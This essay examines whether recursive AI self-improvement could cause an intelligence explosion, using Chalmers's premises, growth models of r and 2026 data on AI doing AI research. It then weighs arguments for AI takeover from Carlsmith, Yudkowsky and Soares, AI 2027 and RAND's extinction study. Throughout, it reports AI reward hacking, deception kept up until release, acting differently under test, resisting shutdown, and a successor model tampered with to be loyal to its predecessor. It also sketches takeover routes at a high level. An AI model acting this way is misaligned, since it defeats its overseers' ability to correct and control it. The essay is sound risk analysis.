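Good went from a machine that designs better machines to an explosion in a single sentence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated the steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

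1. People will build AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon (the extension premise).
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon (the amplification premise).

If all three hold, there will be AI++. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes that no *defeater* intervenes, meaning a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention, so a treaty that banned AI research would not refute the argument.

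One reason to accept the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so humans, who can plan, ought to be able to build it faster. Even so, Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

The extension premise depends on how people build the AI. If they use a method they can keep improving, such as machine learning, a better learning algorithm or a longer training run should take them past the human level. Some methods can't be extended this way. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time, but, as Chalmers remarks, getting better at it would not produce geniuses.

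The argument depends mostly on the amplification premise. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some margin. If its ability to design intelligent systems is greater in proportion, it can build a successor that is ahead of it by the same margin, and the successor can do the same. Chalmers calls the assumption that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence the *proportionality thesis*, and thinks it is the most promising target for opponents.

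The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, or because very intelligent systems are not especially good at designing others. It could also fail because the gains shrink with each generation. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is about 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain, which makes possible only a 2.5% gain, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even if the improvements go on forever.

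Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Both criticisms of the example seem right to me, but they leave open whether the thesis holds for the next few generations of AI.

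"10% more intelligent" also has no agreed meaning. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the first. So he also gives a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming is a good candidate for the first. In that case, the explosion would extend only to abilities that improve with programming. A system that became superhuman at writing software might become much better at mathematics but hardly better at persuading voters.

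### A growth model

Economists who study innovation have a way to quantify the proportionality thesis using *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time research effort doubles. Efficiency means how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Improvements usually get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast at any given moment, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

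If the first doubling takes six months, the results are as follows.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months | Long-run result | Efficiency gain before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | All doublings fit into about 20 months | 100-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | All doublings fit into about 55 months | 1,000,000-fold |
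| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Steady exponential growth | Never reached |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | Progress fades | Never reached |

At *r* = 2 the times add up to about 20 months however many doublings there are, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Taken literally, this means software would be infinitely efficient after 20 months, which is impossible because there is a limit to what chips can do. So *r* must fall below 1 at some point, and the last column shows why the timing matters. Before progress is ten times as fast, software has to become 100 times as efficient at *r* = 2, which may well be possible, but a million times as efficient at *r* = 1.2, and nobody knows whether a fixed stock of chips allows that. An *r* slightly above 1 could therefore produce an explosion in theory but only a mild speed-up in practice.

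The model also leaves out several things that could slow the loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the main ones. Researchers need chips for experiments and data for training. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Some steps also take time, above all training runs, which can last three months or more. In the *r* = 2 row, the fourth doubling would have to take less time than that. Developers can partly get around this by improving a model after its main training run, but it is unclear how much this will help.

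The September paper matters partly because its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition requires much less than infinite growth, and less than Chalmers's AI++, which requires a leap as large as the one from mouse to human.

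### Estimates of *r*

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares the growth of research effort with the growth of efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and a value above 1 would mean an explosion. But the 90% interval extends below 1 in two of the three fields, and together the intervals run from 0.38 to 3.2.

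Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who helped bring *r* into the debate in a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, also co-wrote the September paper. A companion paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden used about 1.2 as its middle value for *r*, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden reached those numbers partly by judging how to adjust thin data. The published estimates therefore lean towards an explosion but don't rule out a fizzle, and their agreement is weak evidence because they aren't independent enough.

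The data behind these estimates are weak, and their flaws could bias the results in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a field. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years in which computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from the chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, gives large gains only at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, *r* would probably be lower than in the past. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a genius may be able to do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

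Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months. A year's worth of advances at today's pace would then take five weeks. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that each later one takes 76% as long as the one before.

The 76% depends on a second assumption, which the main text doesn't mention, that the rate of discovery rises by a factor of 2.6 whenever the number of researchers doubles. That is odd, because the same paper lists duplicated effort among the reasons why adding researchers brings diminishing returns. If the rate only doubled and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. If it rose by only 41%, as a researcher worried about duplication might assume, the speed-up would take almost four years.

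The argument about how large the workforce could be is more persuasive. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person up to a working day. That comes to about 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token figure is wrong by a factor of ten. Frontier companies employ thousands of people. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than present models, and it doesn't show how much 20 million researchers would get done if they were all waiting for the same chips.

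### Objections and replies

Thorstad mainly objects that believers in the singularity assume extraordinary growth in machine intelligence without enough evidence for it. He is criticizing a strong version of the idea, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad argues that in almost every field good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s the same amount led to fewer than one. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from who is working on them.

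That is probably true, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. In those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the 18-fold increase in research effort was only about four doublings. By that count *r* was around 5, far above the threshold of 1. (The effort figure includes money spent on equipment, so *r* for researchers alone would be lower.) Chip progress didn't run away because companies had to hire people to do the research, and the supply of people doesn't double when a chip gets better. An AI explosion depends on whether AI can add researchers faster than ideas become harder to find, which can't be determined from falling productivity alone.

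Thorstad also warns against assuming that a steep curve will continue. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it reached infinity in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion. Fast growth often turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve. This is a good argument against expecting infinite growth, but we can't tell from it where the curve will bend. Population growth slowed, and the world still has five times as many people as in 1900. If AI became a thousand times more efficient and then levelled off, its progress would have followed an S-curve, but most of the fears would still need an answer.

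Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as it was, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to produce "growth spurts". AI might quickly perfect the parts of model training where it is easy to check whether a change helped, then stall on the parts where checking is slow and expensive. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its speed. But a tenfold speed-up is what Chan and colleagues worry about, so someone who believes in a runaway could fully accept this objection and still expect years of progress in a few months.

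Researchers disagree most about whether computing power would prevent a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale, larger models need larger experiments, and software improvements can't cause a runaway without more chips. If small experiments are enough, computing power is much less of a constraint. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and the companies own the data that could settle the question.

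More chips could come from a slower loop, in which better models earn more money to spend on hardware. Construction and local politics limit the speed of that loop. Opposition from residents is a defeater in Chalmers's terms, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Finally, Thorstad argues that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in chess, Go and weather prediction has grown only linearly. Chess and Go are weak examples because their players are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds in a player's favor by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Weather prediction is a better example because forecasts are judged against the actual weather rather than against other forecasters.

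Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) that a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He also distinguished between being good at a task and being good at getting better at it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists another skeptic, the AI researcher François Chollet, among the critics who think that built-in constraints or diminishing returns will stop AI from rapidly passing beyond human comprehension and control. Walsh's distinction was a strong reason for doubt when AI had no record of doing AI research. Now that it has one, people can check whether the doubt holds up.

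In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He tested, among other things, whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether capital was taking a rising share of income, as it should if machines were replacing labor everywhere. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His method is sound for an economic singularity but would probably detect an intelligence explosion late. Companies use their best models internally first, and wider adoption is slow, so AI research could speed up tenfold before the effect appeared in national accounts.

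### What AI does in AI research now

In 2021 Anthropic's staff wrote their code and documents by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says they then began using short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents write and edit entire files. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

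Because code is only part of research, Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development AI "leads", meaning that AI completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The rise is striking, although the exact level is doubtful because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is consistent with the 26% figure. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, the whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI can also help with the work that people still lead, but a company would need a great deal of such help to double its pace.

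OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A system that needs help that often can still be useful, but it can't run a research laboratory on its own.

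The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when he guesses the staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending that much suggests that researchers find the agents useful, though researchers at a rich company don't always consider the cost, and spending doesn't measure what the research produces.

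Tests of AI's research ability give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review, though for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In his September piece *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

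METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had already made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that six models started from a highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed, mostly because so many ideas fail. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would make training about 4% faster, so the agents needed only a small gain to match people.

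Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent of this kind to a robot that helps pick apples. It picks the fruit it can reach and leaves the rest for people with ladders. If AI contributes this way, each new model produces a burst of easy improvements, and then progress slows until a more capable model arrives. A laboratory could therefore look very productive for a month after every release without being in a runaway.

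### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It is the right test for a runaway, because any company can speed up for a while by hiring people and buying hardware.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score. They also take *r* to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. At that value, acceleration sustains itself only if doubling efficiency more than doubles research effort, which means each point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

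They then estimate how much each point has actually added to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was close to zero. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

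The fourfold figure is almost certainly too high. It comes from the engineers' own impressions, and faster engineers speed up only part of the research. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point. But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. If *r* were 1.9, at the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, just below Anthropic's 9%. The studies don't measure research effort in the same way, so this is only a rough check, but it shows how little room there is for error. I think the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but I'm not very confident of that.

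Cunningham and colleagues also think each point is now worth more than it used to be. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold and expect newer systems to be approaching it.

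The most recent public evidence is METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed within a year. That is faster than Anthropic's own earlier finding suggested and is the best sign so far that the feedback has grown stronger. It still isn't a runaway, because this doubling would need to make the next one come sooner, and METR's result covers tasks on which AI should improve first.

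Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve quickly at software, games and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers, while work that depends on slow experiments or human judgment would change little. This could still be dangerous, since breaking into computers is also a task with checkable answers.

### What a runaway would change

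Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to make existing dangers arrive sooner and leave less time for defenses. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person individually. They also fear that a small lead in AI could become a decisive one, letting a company or government ignore the institutions that now hold it in check.

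They admit that the effects might be milder. AI could be superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, and even a superhuman scientist has to wait for experiments to finish and supply chains to grow. Because a runaway would begin inside a company, they want governments to consider requiring developers to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. The spending figures would help to estimate *r*.

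Their remaining worry is about oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice a problem and eventually lose the expertise to recognize one. A misaligned system that did most of the work could then tamper undetected with the training of its more capable successors.

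## Could machines take over by force?

Nobody has shown that an AI takeover is impossible, or in detail how one would succeed. The case for taking it seriously rests on a series of steps. In 2026 AI agents took some of the early ones on a small scale, but no system has come near the last, which is to hold power in the physical world against people trying to take it back.

Researchers worry about something less dramatic than the usual film plot, in which machines become conscious, come to hate their makers and attack them in metal bodies. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explains that an AI could be dangerous without consciousness or hatred if it had goals, autonomy and access to powerful tools. It would not need humanoid robots if it could get people to do physical work by paying or tricking them. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's, from 2003, which Gulf News' *Inside the fierce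 debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* retells. Someone tells a very advanced AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paper clip factories, without any hostility towards the people in its way.

Takeover and extinction are different outcomes. People could lose all power over their future and stay alive, or they could die out without any machine seizing power, for example if a terrorist used AI to design a disease. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as preventable possibilities. Much of the public argument is about extinction, while the more careful versions of the takeover argument are about humans losing power.

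### The argument, step by step

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out one of the most careful versions of the argument. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, science or military strategy. These systems also make plans, and take into account what they would gain from power over people. His argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on one AI dominating all the others.

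The first step concerns how AI systems get their goals. Developers repeatedly reward behavior that scores well on some measure, rather than writing goals into the system directly. The measure may differ from what they meant. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an AI trained to score points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to circle a lagoon indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Even with a good measure, a system can learn a different goal that happens to earn the same score. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level. Its behavior during training hadn't shown which goal it had learned.

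These examples are harmless, and Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He is less convinced that a really intelligent machine would see that its goal was foolish. If programmers build an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing without persuading it that it ought to win.

The next step in the argument is that power helps with almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different objectives would all have reason to protect themselves, acquire resources and stop people from changing their goals. Bostrom later called this *instrumental convergence*. If a company told an AI to win as many customers as it could over ten years, the AI would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody had given it a wish to survive, because it could win no customers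 afterward. It would also have a reason to acquire money and computers, which would help it win more.

That makes power useful to the AI, but seizing it might not be worthwhile. A system that has to translate a letter by noon gains nothing from taking power. Even a system with a ten-year goal might do better by obeying the law, since a failed rebellion would end its chances. So the argument applies mainly to systems whose goals are very long-term and place few limits on how to achieve them. A professor writing in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* also objects that intelligence isn't power, since an AI that wanted to build paper clip factories would need planning permission and would face protesters and courts. This is a good objection if the AI pursues its plans openly.

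The third step concerns a system that would lose a fight today but expects to win one later, and so has a reason to behave well in the meantime. Carlsmith points out that this could go on long after its makers have released it, until conditions change, for instance because other AI systems have already thrown society into disorder. Good behavior in tests would then be weak evidence of good goals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a precondition, meaning that the system has to know that it is an AI and whether it is still in training. Tom's Guide reports that models have already acted differently when they appeared to know they were being tested. That suggests they have some of the awareness this kind of deception would need, but it doesn't show that any of them is waiting for a chance to take over.

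Carlsmith himself calls active deception "a fairly specific behavior". The system must have goals for what happens after its release, gain enough by being released, and fool people who are looking for deception. But he adds that a company might release a dangerous system without being deceived, because the system was profitable, the company overrated its ability to control it, or a competitor was about to release something similar.

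If all this happens, the damage would differ in kind from that of an ordinary accident, because a capable system with a conflicting goal would work against the cleanup. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but, as Carlsmith says, it isn't trying to spread.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

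| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
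| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures, whether or not everyone dies. He rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%.

The numbers are multiplied, so changing any one of them changes the total in the same proportion. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% would double the total to 10%, and lowering it to 10% would cut the total to 1.3%. Someone who thinks in 2026 that the first premise is almost certainly true can replace its 65% with 100%, which gives a total of 7.9%.

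Small changes to every premise matter even more. Carlsmith's six probabilities have the same product as six probabilities of 61%. If each were 46%, the result would be 1%, and if each were 86%, it would be 40%. He got a similar range, about 1% to 40%, using his own low and high guesses. Two people could therefore differ by a factor of 40 even if neither thought any of the steps absurd. The estimate is more useful for identifying which step they disagree about than for deciding how worried to be.

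Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the final estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely, but six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twenty give 12%. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith reckons is about six Hurricane Katrinas, the world would be very different, and the next premise might seem much more likely than it does now. A takeover could also happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith mentions that someone might build these systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

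Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises can also make the estimate too high, because a single premise can contain several conditions. For humanity to lose power permanently, AI systems would have to get control of physical resources, governments would have to fail to stop them, and friendlier AI would have to be unable to help. If each condition is given a 60% chance, multiplying them gives 22%, well below Carlsmith's 40% for the whole step. He also admits a more general doubt, that specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

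He tried to guard against these effects by reformulating the argument with three premises instead of six, and again got about 5%. That is only mildly reassuring because, as he says, he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

### Two full accounts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are far more certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that modern AI is grown rather than designed, so nobody can choose what it will pursue. They compare training with evolution, which "rewarded" people for eating energy-rich food and produced a species that enjoys artificial sweeteners. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares concludes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with methods anything like today's, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die.

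The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which its makers set to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable escapes, copies itself and hides. It releases an engineered disease, makes itself indispensable to the search for treatments, and eventually has the machines it needs to operate without people. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know only the ending, not the events that would lead to it, much as a poor chess player facing Deep Blue could predict the loss but not the moves.

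Carlsmith's table shows how far apart the two positions are. If people build the systems he describes and have strong incentives to do so, his last four premises give a 10% chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe would be the most likely outcome only if those four averaged more than 84%. Part of the gap exists because Soares is talking about AI that is smarter than humans in general, while Carlsmith's systems need only excel at some important tasks. Most of it probably comes from the third and fifth premises, on how hard it is to make a safe system and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get only one try, because the first system able to take over will also be able to prevent a second try.

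"AI 2027", published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a very detailed forecast scenario. Its authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who used to work at MIRI. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to develop the next. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and has aims of its own. The company asks Agent-4 to help design its successor, and Agent-4 starts making the successor loyal to itself.

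OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, and the story then has two possible endings. In one, the company carries on because it fears losing its lead over China. The AI is helpful for a few more years while robots take over the economy, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down and builds AI that people can monitor, but a handful of people gain enormous power.

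Kokotajlo and Lifland called themselves highly uncertain when they announced AI 2027, and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. The timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. Every added detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole, and the same trade-off affects Carlsmith's premises.

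Some of the scenario's predictions can now be checked. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The prediction of how much AI would speed up programming had scored badly, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had been more conservative from the start, during 2025 the AI 2027 team pushed back its dates for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland brought theirs forward again in early 2026.

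If the pace stayed constant, Agent-4 would arrive in about December 2027 at 90% of the predicted speed, September 2028 at 70%, and January 2029 at 65%. The authors graded themselves, though a score of 65% suggests they weren't looking for praise. A larger problem is that revenue and test scores measure how capable AI is becoming, but can't show whether the part people fear, a system like Agent-4 turning against its makers, would happen.

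### What would an AI need in the physical world?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied only the last step, whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

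The team found that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. An AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves, while the power stations and data centers it ran on were losing their staff. The team concluded that it could neither show that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

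The clearest threat RAND's researchers found was extreme global warming. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tons of them would leave nowhere for people to live. That is less than the world's annual plastic production, but it would be very hard to hide. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed that someone was releasing about 13,000 tons a year of a banned refrigerant gas, and within a year they traced much of it to eastern China. RAND's scenario involves many thousands of times as much. The researchers concede that it is unclear what an AI would contribute to such a scheme.

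The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to deceive or persuade people for long enough. The need for human maintainers probably protects people more than any of the other obstacles. Someone has to repair the power lines and replace the chips, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. Robots would therefore matter more for maintenance than for fighting. In both Sable's story and "AI 2027", the AI gets rid of people only after machines can do their work.

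Soares accepts that robots are important, and says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that robots able to build factories that build more robots would be "a new mechanical life form". People might cross the point of no return without noticing. But Scripps News notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his target dates for selling his Optimus robots, which are nowhere near building one another.

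The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objects that RAND set the wrong test, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The group argues that an AI that had taken control could then do anything else at its own pace.

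This is a strong objection if the question is whether AI could take power, which is all that Carlsmith's fifth premise requires. It doesn't answer RAND, which set out to study extinction. The comparison with the Netherlands is also incomplete, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already inside the country and could occupy it. An AI that wanted a similar surrender would need its own way to enforce it. The group suggests that the AI might hire people or win them over with propaganda. In that case, the takeover would depend at least as much on persuasion as on force.

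Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could complete the laboratory work. In Scripps News, he compares it to building with Lego without instructions. The order of the steps, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and if one piece is out of place, the whole thing collapses. He says that if biology were as easy as the stories assume, designing drugs would be easy too. He adds that instructions for chemical weapons are already public, yet the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supply chains.

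Larsen replies that the AI wouldn't have to do the work itself. Scientists already ask chatbots which experiments to run, and a much more strategic system could trick a scientist into making and releasing something dangerous. Soares thinks a self-improving AI might instead use an automated laboratory and need no human help.

Larsen's answer addresses the AI's inability to do physical work, but not the difficulty of that work, since a scientist it tricked would face the same failures as any other. Hong's laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no significant help, supports Xing, though the models it tested are now old. Xing's point about supply chains is weaker in biology than in chemistry. According to CNA, Stanford University researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses and had a mail-order laboratory make them for at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars. If these are the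 16 viruses that a Stanford and Arc Institute team described in a 2025 preprint, they infect bacteria and can't harm people. But the episode shows that a scientist can buy some of the skilled work Xing has in mind.

Critics make a similar case about nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in Scripps News that operators keep nuclear systems physically separate from the internet. She notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, got in on a USB drive. The separation is reassuring about an AI acting alone, but a person can still carry malware in, as happened with Stuxnet. Stuart Russell, quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, thinks an out-of-control AI could persuade people to start a nuclear war or feed false signals to early-warning systems. He also says these fears don't concern current AI, and that for the next year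 or two he is more worried about people misusing it.

These exchanges reflect a disagreement about how much detail people should have to give about a machine takeover. Soares thinks the details hardly matter, because a superintelligent system would find methods beyond human imagination. Russell makes the same point by comparing humans to chimpanzees, who couldn't list the ways humans might wipe them out. Khlaaf replies that evidence must be able to disprove a scientific claim, and Xing calls the appeal to unimaginable powers "handwaving" that is no basis for legislation.

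Nobody can describe how a superintelligence would win, but that is a poor reason to feel safe from an opponent cleverer than everyone. Still, people expect to lose to a chess computer because they have seen chess computers win, and in chess only intelligence counts. No one has seen a contest between people and a superintelligence, and in the physical world the result would also depend on supplies, experiments and time. The chimpanzee argument is a good reason not to rule out a takeover, but no one can use it to work out whether the chance is 1% or 90%.

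### The agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the main outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

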